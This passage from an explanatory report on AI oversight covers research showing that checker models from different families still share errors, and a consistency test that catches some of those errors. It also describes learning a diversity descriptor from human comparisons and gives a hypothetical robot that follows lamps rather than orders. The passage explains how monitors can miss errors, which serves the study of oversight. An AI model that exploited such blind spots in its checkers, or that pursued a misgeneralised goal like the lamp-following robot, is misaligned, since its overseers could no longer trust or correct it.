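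Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The checkers judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent. So an overseer can't treat agreement or consistency as proof that two models are right.

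### Letting people decide what counts as different

People can also help by choosing which differences a search should preserve, even if they can't write down a descriptor. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptor from comparisons. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. If the answer is the second, the program adjusts the descriptor to reduce

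max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃),

where D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the first item to the other two, and m is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 3 and 2, the penalty is 2. It disappears once the third item is at least 1 unit further away than the second. MAP-Elites then searches with the learned descriptor, and the program collects new comparisons as better solutions appear.

In a test with a robot arm, the new method's final archive covered 60% of the positions the researchers wanted to reach, compared with about 20% for methods that learned a descriptor without feedback and 80% for a search that used the true positions. The advantage was smaller in a maze, where the new method covered 27%, the methods without feedback covered 21% to 24%, and the search that used the true positions covered 53%. When people compared sets of generated images, 67% found the new method's more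 diverse, and 25% chose those from ordinary sampling. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and also reports solutions that are more diverse by human standards.

Ding and colleagues used no live human feedback in these searches. A program with access to the true positions made the comparisons in the arm and maze tasks, and a model trained on earlier human judgements made them for images. The experiments show that a search can learn a particular idea of difference from comparisons, but not that people would choose the differences that matter for oversight.

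People can also compare only the behavior they see. Nurses who watched recordings from the mock-up might teach the search to distinguish cautious robots from careless ones, but not robots that follow lamps from robots that follow orders. If the engineers added trips with a lamp over the wrong door, the nurses could point out that difference, and the search would then keep both kinds. Someone would still have to decide which robot to use, because the descriptor only makes the search preserve the difference.
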